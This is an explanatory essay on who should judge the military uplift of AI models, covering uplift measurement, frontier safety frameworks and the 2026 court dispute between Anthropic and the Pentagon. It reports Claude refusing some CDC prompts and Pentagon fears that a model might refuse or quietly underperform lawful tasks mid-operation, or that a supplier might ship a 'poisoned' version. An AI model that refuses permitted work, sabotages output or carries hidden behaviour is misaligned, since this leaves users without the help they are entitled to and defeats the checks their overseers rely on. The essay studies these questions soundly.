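# Whether developers or states should judge the military uplift of AI models

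## What military uplift is and what it means to judge it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, plan supply routes, find targets and steer drones. Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which private companies train and offer to almost anyone who accepts their terms. Such a model can help a farmer, a weapons designer or an insurgent with the same piece of code. Someone therefore has to judge how much help is too much, and people disagree about who should do so.

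Uplift is how much better or faster a person can do a task with an AI model than with the means they already have, or how much more likely they are to succeed. Military uplift is uplift in developing, acquiring or using weapons, or in conducting military operations. It covers rifles, drones and supply convoys as well as nuclear bombs.

### An engineer and a small drone

Suppose an engineer wants a small drone to hold its course after it loses the satellite signal. With textbooks, a search engine, free autopilot software and two colleagues to ask, she would need twelve weeks. If she also has a model that writes code, finds her mistakes and suggests which sensor readings to trust, she needs four. In this invented example, the eight weeks she saves are what people mean by uplift.

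Her twelve weeks are the baseline, meaning what a given person or group could already do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts as harmful uplift only the gain beyond open documents, search engines and ordinary software. A test that denied the engineer those tools would overstate the model's uplift. The baseline also varies by user, so the same model can give different users different uplift. A hobbyist who could never have solved the problem alone may gain a new ability, while an experienced missile team may save an afternoon. These differences make uplift harder to measure.

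According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some researchers use "baseline" to mean the same people's performance before they had the model, while others mean the performance of a separate group working without it. Only a comparison with a separate group, with the model assigned at random, shows the model's own effect, because an engineer might have improved over a year anyway. Researchers call such experiments uplift trials. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes one from March 2026 in which novices answered questions on biosecurity. Those with several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only an ordinary internet search. That effect is large, but it was measured on knowledge tasks and doesn't show how much a model would help a drone engineer.

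*Principles and Guidelines* avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word assumes that the model helps, when a model can also leave people no better off or make them worse. Organisations also use the word differently. The UK's AI safety institute has tied uplift studies to bad actors doing real harm, the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between versions of a model. Two published claims about "uplift" may therefore concern different things, so it helps to check before comparing them.

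A threshold is the amount of uplift at which someone has decided to act. The best-known examples are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each level of capability triggers. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments, under which a company takes a step such as restricting access or withholding a model if tests show that the model has crossed a threshold. Some thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that sets its threshold at "material uplift" towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and promises to measure uplift in controlled trials, but never states how much uplift is material.

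A trial might show that the engineer saves eight weeks, but no trial could settle for the developer whether eight weeks is too much. The answer depends on who she works for, what the drone carries and how much danger people will accept in return for better drones.

### Three parts of one judgement

Judging uplift has three parts. Somebody measures the uplift, somebody sets the threshold for concern, and somebody decides the response, which may be to refuse a customer, withhold a model, require an export licence or do nothing. Measuring how much a model helps a drone engineer requires time for a trial and people who understand both drones and models. Setting the threshold requires a judgment about acceptable risk, and an expert in guidance software has no special authority on that. Carrying out the response requires power over the model or the people who use it.

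One body can do all three. Under a frontier safety framework, the developer runs or commissions the tests, writes the threshold and decides how to respond to the results. Zhang found that twelve developers had published frameworks by April 2026.

The US government has divided the work differently for one military skill, breaking into computer networks. Under Executive Order 14409, the government assesses a model's capabilities, but the developer still decides whether to release it. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark (a government test whose tasks or pass marks are secret) for models' cyber capabilities and work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the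 National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, makes the determination after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They may also decline, since the order rules out using its provisions to create compulsory licensing or clearance before release. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

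A third arrangement has been proposed but not adopted. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, run the tests and that the Commerce Department set the export thresholds. The testers would be independent of the companies, and outside researchers and civil society would share in governing the tests. But a test result would also trigger an immediate change in Commerce's thresholds. If that change is automatic, whoever designs the test does much of the threshold-setting. For example, a drone test flown in clear weather with a good satellite signal would miss the engineer's improvement completely, and the threshold would stay where it was.

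### Help for an enemy and help for one's own army

The argument changes once we specify the engineer's employer. If she works for an armed group, most governments and developers want her uplift to be as small as possible, but if she works for the army of the developer's home country, that country's government usually wants it to be large. *Principles and Guidelines* says that whether uplift is good or bad "depends on who benefits and to what end".

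The US government acted on both wishes within a week. Three days after the order on cyber capabilities, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The two wishes don't contradict each other, but they mean that one office may treat the claim that a model "gives substantial military uplift" as a warning while another treats it as a sales pitch.

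Few people would argue that hostile groups have any right to a model. The dispute is over who can notice that a drug cartel is using a model to improve its drones, and who can stop it. This is difficult partly because armed groups also improve without AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites counts of cartel drone attacks in Mexico that rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. It also concludes that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread from war zones so far. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole rise to models, and a cartel's abilities in 2020 are an outdated baseline for measuring its uplift. Kempkey and colleagues do expect AI-assisted planning to make attacks more frequent and more successful if the groups get hold of capable models, but they say explicitly that they are predicting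 the direction of the change and not its size.

A state already has the legal authority to arm its own soldiers. The dispute is over whether a supplier may withhold a tool, or attach conditions to it, when the buyer is acting within the law. Both parties have an interest in how uplift is judged, since the state gains from the uplift and the developer has interests that include the contract. Even if a defence ministry were the best judge of how much a guidance model adds, it could still be the wrong body to decide, unchecked, how it may use the model.

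*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states may receive less relative uplift than others because their baseline is already high, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when multiplied by specialists, proprietary data and advanced facilities. This point about biology applies reasonably well to drones. A ten per cent improvement across an army's whole drone fleet could change a campaign, while a tenfold improvement for a lone hobbyist produces one decent drone. A threshold designed around the hobbyist will therefore miss the army's gain.

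### Why conventional weapons are harder to bound

Most existing thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks largely share three requirements for a study of such uplift. The users must be non-experts, the model must enable them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and it must give expert-level instruction with a material effect, meaning one that is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

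Those requirements fit the drone engineer badly. She is an expert, and her drone flew before she used the model and will fly somewhat better afterwards, so the model does not take her from having no weapon to having one. Her product may also be legal.

Civilian and military skills overlap in chemistry and biology, as they do in drone guidance. Gupta and Reddie point to research in which AI systems for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. The fields differ in who can lawfully take the last steps toward a weapon. Treaties forbid their member states to make biological or chemical weapons, so a developer who blocks those steps affects almost no lawful customer. For conventional weapons, the lawful customers include nearly every army in the world.

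Military uplift also involves a wider overlap between civilian and military skills. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he was at OpenAI, borrows the term distinguishability from arms-control scholarship, where it means how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. He argues that these uses tend to be hard to tell apart in general-purpose models, because the models switch easily from one field to another. A model that assists with medical diagnosis could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that plans commercial deliveries could plan military supply. Navigation without a satellite signal is as useful to a firm that inspects pipelines as it is to a military. A developer who reads an engineer's questions about it may see only geometry and sensor errors, which don't reveal the purpose.

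Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising way to tell the two kinds of use apart early in development, though he says this is difficult even with that measure. Gupta and Reddie reject computing power as a proxy for danger, and for drones their argument is stronger. They report that Ukraine's military makes large-scale use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, running on modest hardware. A rule that covers only giant models would miss the software on the drone. It might still cover a large model that helped an engineer write that software, but the model's size doesn't show what she used it for.

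Gupta and Reddie propose to judge by effects instead. They count a system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it can already do so or materially helps. To protect civilian research, they add that the harmful use must be immediate or need little modification. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets would therefore not count. But the engineer's code needs hardly any change to move from pipeline inspection to the front line, so it would count, as would the code of every honest maker of inspection drones.

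Governments disagree about what counts as military activity. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that some countries use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others limit them to the battlefield. A ban on "military use" would therefore cover flood rescue in some countries but not in others.

None of this makes conventional uses less serious. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has crowded out discussion of what armies already do with AI, above all surveillance and target selection. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems they link to heavy civilian deaths in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models, so the examples are evidence of the stakes of AI targeting but not of how much a commercial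 chatbot adds to it. Their complaint about priorities still holds, because conventional uses can be killing people even if the category is hard to define.

### Three positions

People who agree on everything above can still part ways on who should judge. There are roughly three positions:

- States should judge, through the defence and export authorities that already decide what their forces may use and what may leave the country.
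- Developers should assess the military uses of their own models and restrict the ones they find too dangerous, whoever the customer is.
- The work should be divided, or legislatures should set the limits and independent assessors do the testing, so that neither a ministry nor a company judges alone.

The first two positions came into conflict in 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out over limits on the use of Claude. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the government as refusing to let a company's usage policy override the state's own view of what is lawful. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds the practical concern that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what a sovereign military is able to decide. Holders of the third position are uneasy with both sides.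 *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO", an objection that applies to good companies as well as bad ones.

The positions differ on four points. The first is knowledge, because measuring the engineer's uplift requires both the developer's knowledge of its model and the military's knowledge of its weapons and missions. The second is accountability. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's board, although secrecy can keep them from learning what their government decided. The third is the risk that no one acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409 will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and a developer is bound by its own promises only as far as it chooses. The fourth is which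 state decides, because the engineer may live in one country, use a model from a second and sell her drone to a third.

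## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

People on every side of the debate cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, often to support more than the courts decided. It began as a contract negotiation and reached two courts because the Pentagon acted against the company under two statutes. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, a divided D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

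### The contract and the two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

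Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, illustrated the danger of autonomous warfare with a system that identifies a military target by itself, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike.

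These two prohibitions were only contract terms. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce them on Pentagon systems or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any exception for Anthropic would now have been an exception to his own rule.

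Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each of the company's prohibitions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Testing Claude could check the claim about weapons, which a better model could make false, but it couldn't show whether surveillance law has a gap.

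### The deadline and the two posts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

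Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a hazard to national security and the second that it was essential, and Judge Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

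Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it demanded.

President Trump responded the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, with a social media post directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. Read literally, this would have barred those firms from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

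### Two statutes, two designations

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain purchases if it finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, and most of the later disagreement is about that difference.

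| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 effort to protect military systems from tampering | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
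| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court the 2018 Act allows |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The case for designating Anthropic under section 3252 rested on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic had pursued the dispute through the press and sought a role in approving operational decisions. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to defence contracts.

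Michael kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the determinations, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the two posts and the section 3252 designation, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. In the same order, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they attributed the determination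 to a refusal by Anthropic, an explanation that became important in September.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin decided the case by summary judgment, without a trial, because she found no dispute about the facts that mattered. Her most important findings are about what Anthropic can do to a model once the Pentagon has it.

The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. The government produced nothing to support Michael's warning about interference in mid-operation, and by the end it had stopped relying on that warning. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might supply a secretly "poisoned"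 future version. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

She also examined the incidents the government cited as reasons for distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another case, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The alleged demand for an approval role came from Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called to request them.

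Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier "an adversary", however stubborn it is. She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered any. The Pentagon's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, had written it instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

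Judge Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and she found that it had not. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and Hegseth in his post and Michael in his memo had both complained about the company's public conduct. The government had also said in a filing that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, she reasoned, signing would not have spared Anthropic from punishment.

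She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting without giving Anthropic a chance to respond. Anthropic learned the factual basis of the designation only through the lawsuit. It had told the court that the measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled against the company on claims concerning several agencies that had taken no final action or had not been involved. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, because the retaliation finding was enough. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, so Anthropic gained no right to sell Claude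 to the Pentagon with the two prohibitions attached.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court considered only the exclusion under section 4713. Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the exclusion.

Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The company has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model to follow written principles that it calls a constitution. The majority held that such training manipulates how the product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

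Anthropic objected that the words around "manipulate" in the definition, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", point to hidden and hostile acts. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority answered that "manipulate" doesn't always imply a bad motive, and that the definition concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

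That reading of the text is defensible but broad. Nearly every commercial developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them would seem to fit the definition. The practical limit would then be the need for the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

The majority had other reasons to think the risk was real. It said that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. It also pointed to a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. RedState reports that Anthropic put into the record press coverage identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The majority concluded, in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's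 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the Pentagon considers necessary and permitted by contract.

The majority rejected both constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 allows notice after an exclusion if the Secretary finds an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth had made that finding. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported stricter AI regulation.

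The ruling covers only the Pentagon and the work that contractors do for it, and ETV Bharat notes that it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. It also doesn't change Judge Lin's decisions on section 3252 and on the President's order to other agencies.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

The majority's ruling and the California decision need not conflict over what the statutes mean, because a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. A contractor can therefore keep using Claude in its civilian business while removing it from Pentagon work.

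The two courts are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would not have led to the measures she reviewed without the public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the refusal was the reason for the exclusion. The findings differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a ban on all commercial dealings, which go far beyond what is needed to replace a supplier, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same argument, so the difference in scope can't fully explain the disagreement.

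The two courts also weighed the technical facts differently. Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in the Pentagon's hands, and the evidence indicated that it couldn't. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with what Anthropic builds into a model before delivery. Both can be right, because a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still arrive trained to refuse an order. The Pentagon's tests might catch that, and Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that they wouldn't. Katsas's concern seems stronger for rare situations that the tests might not include than for the kinds of task the Pentagon already rehearses with each model.

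On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which still listed the case as open in November. The government had appealed against Judge Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the case says about uplift

The courts dealt only with the response, the last of the three parts of judging uplift, and only where a buyer and a supplier fail to agree on terms. Neither had to decide how much Claude helps a soldier, how much help would be too much, or who should judge either question. Judge Lin's order lets the Pentagon buy elsewhere, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets it keep Anthropic out of its contractors' defence work. Because Hegseth chose exclusion over the Defense Production Act, neither court ruled on whether the government could have forced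 Anthropic to supply Claude without the two prohibitions.

The Pentagon's own testing is the closest the record comes to a measurement of uplift. According to Judge Lin, evaluators gave each new Claude model prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Such tests can show whether Claude does a task well, but they don't measure uplift, which is how much a unit gains over its existing tools.

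Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons also differed from the usual concern about uplift. Frontier safety frameworks restrict models for being too capable, whereas Amodei argued that Claude was not capable enough to be trusted with the task. If Claude became more reliable, this objection would weaken even as the model's military uplift grew. His objection to surveillance was closer to a claim about uplift, because he argued that AI lets a government do far more than it could before. Nobody measured the difference, and neither side needed a measurement to argue about the contract.

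The case could still affect how developers respond to uplift. The first restriction Katsas describes, the block on making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, is the kind of safeguard developers add when they fear a model will help too much. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, that block also counts as manipulating the product. The Pentagon wouldn't necessarily exclude a company for it, and the dispute was never about those weapons. But under this ruling, if a developer trains its models to refuse military tasks because of uplift, its good reasons don't count when the Pentagon decides whether it is a supply-chain risk.

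## The case for leaving the judgement to states

The courts left open who should judge military uplift. The Trump administration and its allies think the US constitution already settles the question. The armed forces take orders from an elected president and the civilians he appoints, so the country chooses who can order killing on its behalf. On this view, a company that limits what the military may do with a lawful tool takes some of their authority over the military without being given it.

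### Civilian command and the supplier's veto

In the post announcing Anthropic's designation, Hegseth argued that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

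The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, made this argument in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that decisions about warfighting must stay with officials who are accountable under the Constitution, and that operational control can't rest with "a private permission structure". She also argues that a company such as Anthropic, which sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable to the country's future, can't then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

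After Judge Lin ruled against the government, the institute stated its view more narrowly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a company becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, he would have taken away the freedom to turn down government business, so someone can hold the institute's view and still think the threat was wrong.

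In The Washington Times (2026), Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in AI policy, compared AI developers with others who build and maintain military equipment. During the Second World War, Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant in Michigan and never asked to review the target lists. Oshkosh Defense, which makes armoured vehicles used across the US military, has never publicly questioned where the military sends them. Mechanics who tune fighter jets don't approve the flight paths either. Leamer asks why a software engineer in San Francisco should have more say over a mission than the generals or Congress.

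The argument is most pressing when lives depend on a quick answer. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Emil Michael was outraged in early December 2025 by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, which Claude could help to stop. Anthropic offered exceptions, but Michael told the California court that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. An officer with ten minutes to spare would have to reach the right person at the company, explain a secret situation and wait for an answer, though Anthropic may have seen this arrangement as flexible.

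Michael also feared slower damage. According to Gizmodo, he argued on CNBC in March that policy preferences "baked into the model" could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. For that to happen unnoticed, Claude would have to do a contractor's design work badly instead of refusing it, whereas its refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were open. An open refusal could still do harm in battle, and the D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to that danger when it ruled for the Pentagon. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

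The record doesn't show Anthropic stopping any operation, and the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but it couldn't switch at once. A week after Trump's order, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Anthropic's AI in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. A customer that dependent has good reason to care about the conditions in its contract, even if the supplier has never enforced them.

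Some people with experience of command sided with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit docket lists a brief supporting the company from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from former senior national security officials. Their support doesn't mean they reject civilian command, since a person could accept the whole case for leaving the judgement to states and still think the Pentagon should simply have bought from someone else.

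### How states already review weapons

States also have a practical claim to the judgement, because they have reviewed weapons for decades. The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. It requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

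The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a guide in 2006, and a review along those lines would go roughly as follows if an army wanted to buy the engineer's drone and arm it:

1. Military lawyers decide whether the item is a weapon or a means of warfare. An armed drone is one, but the same drone inspecting a pipeline is not.
2. They collect evidence about the drone's purpose, its accuracy after it loses the satellite signal and the injuries its warhead causes. Much of this comes from the maker and from the army's own tests.
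3. They check whether any treaty the state has joined, or any customary rule, bans the weapon outright. Treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example.
4. If there is no such ban, they apply the general rules. An army may not use a weapon that it can't direct at a military target, or one that causes unnecessary suffering. A drone that drifts half a kilometre off course could fail here.
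5. They approve the drone, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as keeping it away from towns. If the maker later changes it substantially, they review it again.

A state that buys a weapon must judge for itself whether the weapon is legal, and can't just accept the seller's opinion. Since a government can't pass this legal responsibility to its supplier, it has a fair claim to judge the military uplift of AI models as well.

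The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 36 doesn't bind it. But the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974, three years before the treaty. When the Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses", it already has lawyers who judge which weapons are lawful.

The Pentagon also has a procedure for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording is flexible and doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

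Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design keeps the weapon within the time and area the commander intends, limits the consequences of failure and resists interference. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

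Before the military fields the weapon, three officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then they expect trained operators, controls that people can understand, a further legal review and results from realistic tests. If the system changes later, including through machine learning, the Pentagon must test it again.

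The Pentagon's rules exempt some weapons from the senior approvals, including those that operators supervise while defending a base or a ship against a sudden or massed attack. That is close to the missile scenario that Michael and Amodei argued about. The state's procedure is better than the company's on this point because it provides for urgent defence in advance, whereas under Anthropic's prohibition someone would have had to request an exception.

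But the directive is an internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or set aside. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for research and engineering is one of the three people who approve an autonomous weapon for development. Michael, who holds that post, negotiated to remove Anthropic's limit on such weapons. The review therefore isn't independent of the department's wish to have a weapon, though this doesn't show that he would approve a bad one.

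Neither procedure measures uplift. The lawyers ask whether a weapon is legal, and the senior officials ask whether it works as intended under human direction. The engineer's drone could pass both reviews whether it added almost nothing to the army's existing fleet or greatly increased its strength. The directive also doesn't cover a model that only suggests targets for a person to approve, because the model doesn't engage them itself. Lawyers disagree about whether such a tool counts as a means or method of warfare under Article 36. Much of what a general-purpose model does for an army may therefore fall outside both reviews.

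Supporters of state judgement can reply that governments could extend the reviews to these tools, and that the law of war already holds a commander responsible for an attack, even when software proposed it. This is reasonable, but the extended reviews are only a possibility, and the existing ones weren't designed to judge uplift.

### What "lawful" permits

Under the phrase "all lawful uses", the law sets the limits that Anthropic wanted to set by contract. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News. If so, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting Anthropic's two prohibitions.

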